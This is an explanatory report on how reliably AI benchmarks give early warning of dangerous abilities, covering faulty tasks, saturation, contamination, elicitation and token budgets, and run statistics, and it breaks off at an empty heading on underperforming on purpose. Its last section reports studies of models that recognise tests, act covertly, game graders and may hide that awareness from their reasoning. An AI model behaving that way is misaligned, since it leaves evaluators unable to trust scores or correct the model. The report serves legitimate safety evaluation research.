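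Zhu and colleagues assessed ten widely used benchmarks for AI agents and found faults in the tasks of seven, the scoring of seven and the reporting of all ten. Some of the faults made agents look more capable than they were. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, 38% of the airline tasks are requests the agent should refuse, and it passes these if it leaves the booking records unchanged. An agent that did nothing passed all of these tasks and outscored an agent built on GPT-4o.

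Other faults made models score below their true ability. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, relied on live websites whose layout later changed. This broke 13 of the 46 tasks in one section and lowered a leading open-source agent's measured performance by 28 percentage points. Faults like this are worse for early warning because evaluators will probably look closely at a surprisingly high score on a dangerous ability but may be glad to accept a low one.

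### What audits of the tasks found

Some of the best-known benchmarks contained many faulty tasks. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. After re-reviewing a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about one in twenty problems contained an error, which was far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people were checking them. The resulting update of 12 June, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems in the set.

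The first reviewers were also expert mathematicians, so expert review alone was not enough to catch the errors. The problems can take a specialist hours or days to solve, so checking them is slow. Tests of dangerous abilities probably have a similar weakness, because fewer people can tell whether the official answer is right as tasks get harder.

OpenAI found problems in two software engineering benchmarks. It created the first, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024 by having people review 500 tasks from real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve and, according to the blog Useful Machines, found material faults in 59.4% of them. In some, the scoring software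 rejected working solutions.

That percentage applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, and faulty tasks are likely to be overrepresented among them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Auditing the tasks a model fails is a good way to find tasks that understate ability, but it will miss most of the tasks that a model can pass without having the ability.

The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, did not last. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that many instructions were vague or misleading and some of the scoring was too strict. A contributor to *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, audited the full set separately and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some tasks required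 the exact names the original programmers had used, which a model could only guess or remember.

Epoch AI audited its own work on FrontierMath, and OpenAI audited its own work on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI did not create SWE-bench Pro, but it had recommended the benchmark and its models are scored on it. Of the four audits, only the forum audit was done by someone with no evident stake in the benchmark. The organisations deserve credit for publishing results that reflected badly on their earlier judgement, but outsiders had already relied on the faulty scores. OpenAI uses coding benchmarks in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, which sets its High and Critical thresholds, and warns that flawed tests can misrepresent the case that a model is safe.

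A short calculation shows how such faults would affect an alert. Let b be the share of tasks that no agent can pass, f the share that any agent passes, and p the model's success rate on the sound tasks. The model's score is then

(1 − b − f) × p + f.

The break-in test has fifty tasks, and solving twenty of them, or 40%, triggers the alert. If 30% of the tasks are broken and none are free passes, a model that can solve half of the sound tasks scores 35% and does not trigger the alert. If none are broken but 38% are free passes, as in the τ-bench airline tasks, a model that can solve only 5% of the sound tasks scores 41% and triggers it. Evaluators who repair a test therefore also have to recalculate the alert threshold, because the old one no longer corresponds to the same ability.

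### When models outgrow the test

A sound test can become less useful as models improve. METR's time-horizon suite has 228 tasks, but only five of them take people 16 hours or longer. When METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it could conclude only that the model's 50% time horizon was "at least 16 hours".

To find a model's 50% horizon, evaluators need some tasks short enough for it to solve and others long enough for it to fail. Five long tasks are too few to find where it starts to fail, because even a model that solved all five could have a true success rate as low as 48% on tasks of that length, at the usual 95% confidence level. Two later models might both be rated "at least 16 hours" even if one had a horizon of 20 hours and the other 100.

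In the break-in case, a suite with this ceiling could still trigger the alert at 8.4 hours. Afterwards, it could not show whether the model was at 16 hours or already at 40, which the developer needs to know to decide how quickly to put safeguards in place. From then on, the score would hardly change from one model to the next, so it would not reveal a sudden jump in ability.

Cyber tests have reached this point too. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on LessWrong, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of the Cybench benchmark with thirty attempts at each task. Anthropic acknowledged that it could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". The model scored 66% on another test, CyberGym, with one attempt at each task, so a developer may stop finding a test useful even when scores are well below 100%.

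Whether a test is saturated depends on which models are being tested. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, points out that a saturated set of questions may still measure weaker models well. A developer could keep an old test for its smaller models and use a harder one for its most capable ones.

Harder tests can take months to build, as Zero Energy did, so evaluators who begin a new test when the best models are already near the top score on the old one may finish it too late. They should start while those models still score in the middle of the old test's range, and include tasks well beyond what the models can do.

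### Keeping the answers out of training

Contamination can occur even when developers act in good faith, because training data include much of the public internet. When researchers wrote new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, models did significantly worse on them. Bean and colleagues take this as likely evidence of contamination. They recommend checking for contamination when a benchmark is created and keeping some of the tasks private for later comparison. They also recommend adding a canary string, a distinctive piece of text in the benchmark's files that people can search for in training data.

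Contamination makes early warning less reliable, even though it usually leads evaluators to overestimate a model's ability, which is the more cautious error. If a model has memorised half of the answers, its score is already high and rises less when its real ability improves. Evaluators who learn that high scores often reflect memorised answers may also start to dismiss high scores that reflect real ability.

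Developers can also fit their methods to a benchmark without training on it, by trying many techniques and keeping those that raise the score. The model then gets better at that benchmark in particular. Keeping the questions private does not fully prevent this, because developers can keep adjusting their methods as long as they receive scores.

The strictest protection is blind data, which the developer never sees. NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026, which lets developers volunteer their models for tests on blind data in a closed environment. NIST supplies the data and the scoring, so every model is given the same test. The first three tasks involve image analysis, so the programme does not yet provide early warning of dangerous abilities. A similar arrangement for cyber or biological tests could prevent contamination and keep hazardous questions out of public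 view.

FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, which protected them from contamination but left few people in a position to notice their errors. SWE-bench Pro's tasks were public, so a volunteer could audit all of them. But Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' own histories, The Decoder reported. A test of dangerous abilities should probably stay secret, but outside experts should be able to inspect the tasks in confidence, and evaluators can publish retired tasks that are safe to share.

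### One question or a whole conversation

The form of a test also affects what it measures. On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations for safety evaluations in which it criticised tests built from single prompts. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's reasoning that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Someone who wants harmful help can seek it gradually, through questions that may each look innocent on their own.

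Anthropic gives the example of a user who is planning a romance scam but claims to be helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. For such cases, the company recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model writes, so the conversation can develop differently each time (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

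Testing a model over several messages is closer to how people misuse models, but it makes scores harder to compare. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer to each message, whatever came before. It would fail 2% of single-message tests and 18% of ten-message conversations. Two developers could report very different failure rates for equally safe models just because one used longer conversations. A shared standard would have to fix the number of messages, and probably also which model plays the user, since a more persistent one will get more harmful answers.

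Anthropic also warns against judging safety by refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on such a test but fail a user in crisis. Kumari adds that models used as judges can rate a harmful answer as safe because it includes a warning. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to check automated judges against human experts and to measure needless refusals as well as harmful answers.

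These recommendations mainly concern a model's behaviour with its safeguards in place, but longer conversations are also useful in tests of its maximum capability. A novice rarely solves a practical problem with one question, and a test made of single questions leaves out the follow-up questions and corrections through which a model might help.

### From test scores to help in the laboratory

Biology provides the best evidence of how far benchmark scores can overstate the help a model gives in practice. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models make novices better at laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five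 tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and there was no sign on this measure that the models helped.

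Results on the smaller steps suggest that the models may have helped. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

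Participants' conversation records help explain why high test scores did not lead to finished work. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For a task that required designing genetic material, they often suggested the wrong sequences and supplies, and novices could not easily spot the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A written test that gives the model a well-framed problem does not measure how hard it is to know what to ask and to carry out the answer by hand.

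The null result is weak evidence that models gave no help. Only nine people finished, and the confidence interval for the main measure runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the completion rate more often than not. Some of the other participants might have finished if they had been given more than eight weeks.

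The trial's participants were mostly undergraduates working alone, so it also cannot show how much the models help people with more training or groups that share the work. It tested models from mid-2025, and its results do not carry over to newer ones, which may make fewer of the design errors that held participants back. People may also have become better at using models. The paper was published in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, which is late for an early warning.

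Trials like this are too slow to trigger an alert, but they can help a developer interpret benchmark scores. If novices using a model that scores 80% on a written test do no better in the laboratory than novices without it, that score alone is poor evidence of danger. The developer could then test skills the written test misses, such as spotting a novice's mistake from a photograph, and see whether those scores predict success in the next trial.

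A developer may have to decide on safeguards before it has conclusive evidence. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests are not strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, partly because the tests may leave out physical obstacles. It still judges that Anthropic was largely justified in activating stricter safeguards, because the results made the danger plausible. A written test can justify precautions, but a developer that wants to relax them needs better evidence. Ideally, this would come from a trial that uses the model it plans to release and is large enough to rule out a dangerous increase in what amateurs can do.

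## Running the test: eliciting full ability and stating the uncertainty

The same model can score very differently on the same test, depending on how evaluators run it. In the break-in case, the developer has to decide which instructions and tools the model gets, how long it may work and how many attempts it may make. Chance also affects the score, so the developer has to work out how far the model's true success rate could be from the measured one.

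### What raises or lowers a score

Elicitation means prompting, equipping or tuning a model so that a test shows what it can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main techniques. Evaluators can prompt the model to plan or to split a task into parts, and give it tools such as a command line. They can build scaffolding that makes the model check and revise its work, have several copies criticise each other's answers, or generate many answers and pick the best. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. In the break-in case, a model without a command line can only describe an intrusion, so testing it that way would reveal little about whether it can carry one out.

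Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. According to the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, higher effort generally improves scores but costs more, and the improvement can be especially large in advanced mathematics.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Evaluators use "pass@k" for a score that counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. The same model can score 10% on pass@1 and 65% on pass@10, so readers need to know k before they compare two scores.

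Some low scores come from faults in how a company runs the model on its servers. The company may store the model's numbers at lower precision to save computing power, limit how much text the model can take in, or format its instructions wrongly. These faults are hard to detect from an average score. The Network advises evaluators to compare early results with published ones and investigate any large difference.

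Refusals can have the same effect. Suppose a model solves half of the practice break-ins it attempts but refuses to attempt 12 of the 50. It solves 19 of the remaining 38, one short of the alert threshold of 20, when it could have solved 25 by attempting them all. Evaluators can catch this by reading the records of failed runs and searching them for common refusal phrases. They may still miss a model that fails on purpose without refusing.

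### How much a larger budget reveals

Evaluators usually limit how long a model can work on a task by capping its tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. These caps keep tests affordable. Until recently, models got stuck early, so the caps seldom changed the results. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that this has changed for cyber tasks since November 2025.

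AISI and the security company Irregular each tested older and newer models on some of their private cyber tasks with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Newer models kept improving at budgets where older ones gained less. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The samples were large enough to show this trend but too small to give precise success rates, and AISI could not fully separate the effects of the models and the scaffolding.

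A low token cap can make models look both less capable and slower to improve. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the leading models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks was about two hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. The developer's safety margin allowed for true ability being twice the measured ability, but the larger cap raised the measured horizon sevenfold. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it in May 2026. The larger cap also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third.

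Longer tasks need larger token budgets. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. No model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that AISI expects to take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the developer capped its tests at 2.5 million tokens, evaluators would learn almost nothing about the model's ability from a failure on a forty-hour intrusion.

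Larger budgets help more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 with much larger budgets on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The table shows the average gain over scores at the usual budget, which is the top of the range where published budgets vary.

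| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

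The gains on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath test used only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their usual token budgets are already large. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks, but it measured the gain from raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million. An elicitation gap is hard to interpret if the starting budget isn't reported.

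Scores also rose more when McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points to the first-submission score with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. Whether a test should include feedback depends on the threat model. An intruder can usually see at once whether an attack on a computer has worked, but someone trying to grow a virus may wait days to find out. The study also credited a run if any of its submissions was correct, and on most benchmarks the scores fell when only the first or last submission counted. The higher score is a reasonable guide to the help available to an attacker who can recognise success, but it overstates the help available to a novice who can't tell which answer is right.

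At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular suggests comparing budgets by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success falls as a larger budget allows more successes, then rises as the extra tokens go to attempts that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good guide to what a criminal with little money could do, but a poor one for a hostile state, which might gladly pay ten times as much per success.

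Evaluators can tell whether the token budget is large enough by plotting the success rate against tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten curves were still rising even at 50 million tokens. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but different tools or scaffolding might still raise the score.

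### Tuning on separate tasks

Elicitation involves trial and error, and evaluators who try many set-ups on the same tasks can mistake luck for improvement. Suppose the developer tries twenty prompts on its fifty practice break-ins, and with every prompt the model has a 40% chance of solving each task. The scores would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, and the best of the twenty would average about 53%. If the developer reports that score, it overstates the model's success rate by about 13 points, and the apparent gain will probably vanish on new tasks.

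Overstating a dangerous ability can lead to under-elicitation, even though it may seem like a cautious error. The developer may stop looking for better prompts because it thinks it has already found one. It may also compare the inflated score with an older model's score from only two prompts, and mistake the effect of the extra prompting for a jump in ability.

To prevent this, the Network recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap. The sizes below are rules of thumb, and a very large benchmark could use a smaller share for tuning. The developer could divide its fifty tasks like this:

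| Set | Network's starting point | Break-in case | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2–5 tasks | 3 | Read the model's work closely and find obvious faults |
| Tuning | 70–80% | 35 | Compare prompts, tools and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% | 12 | Produce the reported score |

The developer first uses the three exploratory tasks to check that the model understands the instructions, the tools work and the scoring software accepts correct solutions. If others have published results for the same model and test, it checks that its own results are broadly similar. It then tries different prompts, scaffolds and levels of reasoning effort on the 35 tuning tasks, and records each change, the reason for it and its effect. Nobody looks at the 12 evaluation tasks until the developer has chosen the final set-up. The developer then runs those tasks and reports the score, even if it is disappointing.

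The Network wrote this guidance mainly for tests in which software marks a model's answers, but says that many of its practices also apply to agents. Agent tests often have few tasks, so a three-way split leaves very few for the reported score. If only twelve of fifty tasks were left, the equivalent of the alert threshold of twenty out of fifty would be five out of twelve. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task would miss the threshold about 19% of the time on twelve tasks, compared with 6% on all fifty. The developer could avoid this by tuning on similar tasks from elsewhere and keeping all fifty for the reported score.

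### Identical conditions or best performance

Identical instructions may suit some models better than others, but if evaluators tune the set-up for each model, a higher score may partly reflect better tuning. According to the Network, the prompts and settings can vary if the aim is to find each model's best performance, but should stay the same if the aim is to see how models respond to a particular prompt. The marking rules stay the same in both cases.

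A developer needs both kinds of result for early warning. It estimates the doubling time by comparing models tested under the same conditions, but it compares the alert threshold with the best performance it can obtain. AISI similarly keeps its 2.5-million-token cap for measuring trends but allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing all models over the same wide range of token budgets. Evaluators can then compare models at any budget in the range and see which are still improving at the largest one.

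The choice of scaffold can change which model appears strongest. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) analysed 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks. It measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably each benchmark would rank models if evaluators used different tasks and scaffolds. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models.

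Adding tasks does little to solve this. Let M be the variance from lasting differences between models, and S the variance that arises because some scaffolds suit some models better. With n scaffolds and an unlimited number of tasks, reliability can be no higher than

M / (M + S/n).

If M and S are equal, a benchmark with one scaffold cannot exceed a reliability of 0.5, while one with three scaffolds can reach 0.75. In the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied, an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. Their study is about ranking models, not whether a score passes a fixed threshold, but the choice of scaffold matters for thresholds too. Attackers can often choose their own scaffold, so a developer that tests with only one may miss the one that makes its model dangerous.

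### Variation between tasks and between runs

A score depends partly on which tasks are in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two things that a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model performs on the questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would perform on all the similar questions that the test could have included. The developer cares about generalised accuracy, because criminals will attack networks other than its fifty practice networks.

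Generalised accuracy is more uncertain because the choice of questions adds to the error. For a test with n tasks and r runs of each, the standard error of the average score is

√(B/n + W/(n × r)),

where B is the variance in the model's success rate between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. For benchmark accuracy, B drops out because the tasks are fixed.

Two models can each solve half of the fifty break-ins, with five runs per task, and still have different margins of error. One solves the same 25 tasks on every run and never solves the others, so B is 0.25 and W is zero. The other has a 50% chance on every task, so B is zero and W is 0.25. The 95% margin of error for generalised accuracy is about 14 percentage points for the consistent model and 6 for the inconsistent one. More runs per task would not narrow the consistent model's margin, but more tasks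 would.

Keller and colleagues compared simple averages with generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. They tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks. The two methods gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy, but the mixed models often gave narrower intervals. Those narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions that evaluators need to check, such as how difficulty varies between questions.

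NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives an example of what an average can hide. A group of models scored about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and the other about logical arguments. On the table questions, their answers were more consistent from run to run than on the logic questions, but their success varied more from question to question. On a third set, of advanced science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. A developer that sets its alert threshold by what human experts find hard should check for the same mismatch in its own tasks.

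### How consistent agents are

A model's results can vary between runs even when the task and set-up stay the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, giving each model five attempts at 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words. The results still varied, partly because small rounding differences arise when servers handle many requests at once.

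The Princeton researchers found that models often failed tasks they could solve on other attempts. Many models also did worse when the researchers paraphrased the instructions, although most handled simulated tool failures well. The models became much more accurate over 24 months, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. These findings come from two benchmarks, each run with one scaffold, so other set-ups could give different results.

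Consistency scores need careful interpretation in early warning. If p is a model's success rate on a task, Rabanser and colleagues score its consistency as (2p − 1)². A model that always fails or always succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A model that goes from never completing an intrusion to completing it in half its attempts therefore scores as less consistent, even though it has become more dangerous. This may partly explain why McFadyen and colleagues found clearer progress on a different measure, how often models succeed on the tasks they can solve at all. Newer models did better on this measure on five of six benchmarks.

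Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to warn evaluators against presenting a single run as proof of reliable capability. A single failure is equally weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and a criminal who can keep trying needs to succeed only once.

Consistency matters more when a single failure would end the attack, for example by alerting the victim. A developer assessing that threat might want to know how often a model would succeed sixty times in a row, but have run each task only ten times. If it raises each task's measured success rate to the sixtieth power, it will treat success as certain on any task the model solved in all ten runs. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) puts the average error of a simple method like this at about 12 percentage points. A method that first estimates how success rates vary across tasks cut the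 error to about 5 points.

### What ten runs can establish

Suppose a model fails an intrusion test ten times out of ten. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance is 5%, so the upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten failures the bound is about 26%. A model that never succeeded in the test might therefore succeed in one in four attempts. To rule out a success rate of 5%, the developer would need 59 failures in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If one run succeeded, the developer would need 93 runs in total.

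These numbers of runs are affordable for many tests. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, 59 runs of one task would cost about $590, and 59 runs of all fifty break-ins would cost about $29,500. Larger simulated networks can cost more because they need bigger budgets.

AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones" show how uncertain an estimate from ten runs can be. AISI reported that an early version of the model completed the network in three of ten attempts and a later version in six of ten. The table gives exact binomial intervals for these results and for a model with no successes.

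| Successes in 10 runs | 95% interval | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–31% | 26% |
| 3 | 7–65% | 61% |
| 6 | 26–88% | 85% |

The intervals for three and six successes overlap widely. If both versions had the same true success rate, a difference of at least three successes in either direction would arise by chance about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). These twenty runs alone are therefore weak evidence of improvement, though the later version was probably better, since it was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network. Partial progress can add information. The early version completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, so many of its failed attempts got a long way.

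An alert rule should take this uncertainty into account. Suppose the developer wants an alert when a model can complete a simulated network in at least 30% of attempts, and it runs the test ten times. If it uses the measured rate, the alert goes off at three successes. A model with a true success rate of exactly 30% would get fewer than three successes 38% of the time. If the developer instead raises the alert whenever the upper bound is at least 30%, one success is enough, and the chance of missing the same model falls to 3%.

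The stricter rule produces more false alarms. With ten runs, a model with a true success rate of only 10% would trigger the alert 65% of the time. The developer can reduce false alarms by running the test more times. With fifty runs, the upper bound stays below 30% if the model succeeds no more than nine times, so the same model would trigger the alert only about 2% of the time. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to test more thoroughly if they want to avoid unnecessary delays. A rule based on the measured rate gives no such incentive, because a short test may miss the danger and let the developer proceed.

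The same reasoning applies to the practice break-ins, where the alert threshold is a 40% success rate. With one run of each of the 50 tasks, the upper bound falls below 40% only if the model solves 13 or fewer. The developer should therefore treat 14 or more solved tasks as an alert, instead of waiting for 20. It should also fix the number of runs in advance, because the calculation no longer holds if the developer can keep testing until the result looks safe.

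The upper bound covers only the uncertainty from chance. It assumes that the runs are independent, and it applies only to the model version, tools and token budget that the developer tested. Even 59 failures in a row at 2.5 million tokens would not rule out frequent success at 50 million, so the developer still needs the elicitation allowance in its margin.

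## Detecting models that recognise the test, cheat or act outside it

The calculations so far assume that a model tries its best and gets its score by doing the task. In the break-in case, the model might instead recognise the practice network and behave more carefully, deliberately fail intrusions it could complete, or find the hidden text without breaking in. If it did any of these, more runs would narrow the margin of error, but the score would still be misleading.

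### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Its effect on the result depends on what the test measures. A test of propensity may understate the danger if the model behaves well because it expects to be judged, or overstate it if the model behaves badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. In a test of capability, recognition does little harm as long as the model still tries. A model that breaks into a network it knows is for practice has still shown that it can break in. The score becomes unreliable if recognition leads the model to underperform or cheat.

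Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a study with OpenAI in which the models' awareness of being tested complicated the results. The researchers were looking for scheming, the secret pursuit of goals that a developer did not intend. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI reported that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

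The models also began to mention testing more often in the reasoning text they write before answering. The rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. A summary of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* on the LessWrong forum attributes part of the improvement to this awareness. To test whether awareness affected behaviour, the researchers added remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" to the reasoning text or removed them, which changed how often the models acted covertly.

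Stated awareness probably explains only some of the improvement. If both rates come from the same runs, the additional runs in which the models stated it could directly account for about 2.2 points of o3's 12.6-percentage-point improvement and 4.6 of o4-mini's 8.4. Unstated awareness could account for more.

The same summary reports a larger increase in evaluation awareness, from 2% to 20.6%, during an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed only to improve capabilities. The run included no safety or anti-scheming training. This result comes from only one run, but it suggests that awareness can grow as a side effect of making a model more capable.

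*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collects other measurements from 2025. Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in scheming tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's spoken awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. These rates come from different tests, so they do not form a trend.

Researchers also measure awareness by asking models whether a transcript (a record of what a model read, wrote and did) comes from a test or from ordinary use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues did this with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li and colleagues used a similar design with 12 models, 13 benchmarks and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. For each model, they used a fifth of the transcripts to select up to five of the most effective questions from a pool of 20. They scored each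 transcript by the share of questions to which the model answered "test".

Both studies report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen transcript of ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Needham and colleagues found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks. Li and colleagues' values ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each company's family, but the Anthropic comparison runs from a small model to a large one, so some of the difference between them may come from size.

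The method affects these numbers considerably. Questions that worked well for one model could work poorly for another, and using a fixed set lowered the measured AUROC by up to 0.08. The choice of ordinary-use transcripts also mattered. Every model rated conversations written by Claude as more like ordinary use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote the conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, enough to change the ranking of models. A standard for measuring awareness would therefore have to specify how evaluators choose both the questions and the transcripts.

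### Why silence proves nothing

A model that never mentions testing may still have recognised the test. Li and colleagues note that models that write no reasoning text before answering mention evaluations in under 1% of runs, but their behaviour does not clearly suggest that they are unaware of being tested. When a model writes out its reasoning, the text may still leave out things that influenced its behaviour.

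Suppose a model recognises the test in a share a of runs and mentions it in a share s of those. Evaluators then see awareness in a share

a × s

of all runs, and they cannot tell from this number whether a or s has changed.

This problem arose when outside groups tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of Apollo Research's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Suppose GPT-5.5 recognised 60% of the tests and therefore mentioned about 72% of those. GPT-5.6 Sol could have recognised only 22% of the tests and mentioned the same share of those, or it could still have recognised 60% and mentioned only 27% of those. OpenAI acknowledges that either explanation is possible.

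By contrast, on a suite of its own tests, OpenAI found slightly more "metagaming" in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5. Metagaming is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and OpenAI uses another model to search for it in the reasoning text. The two groups' findings are compatible because metagaming is a broader category than evaluation awareness and the groups used different tests. A claim that a model has become "less aware" means little unless it specifies the test and the behaviour counted.

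Asking a model directly has the opposite weakness, because the question may prompt it to look for signs of a test. Li and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper limit on what the model would notice unprompted. That limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which they did not test. Developers can also look for signs of awareness in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while working. This method does not depend on what the model writes, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely have for the leading commercial models.

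Training can make a model's silence about being tested even less informative. If a developer penalises a model for writing about tests, the model may stop mentioning them but still recognise them. METR (2026) cites this kind of pressure as a reason to approve of OpenAI's policy of not training against the reasoning text. Evaluators who report that a model rarely mentions being tested in its reasoning should therefore also state whether the developer trained on that text.

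One remedy is to make the test resemble ordinary use as closely as possible. OpenAI does this with what it calls deployment simulation, in which the new model writes the final reply in past conversations with real users. Metagaming was extremely rare in these simulations and much more common in some other tests, especially impossible coding tasks. The method suits questions about everyday behaviour but is less useful for the practice break-ins, because few ordinary conversations contain a complete attack on a company's network.

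### Underperforming on purpose

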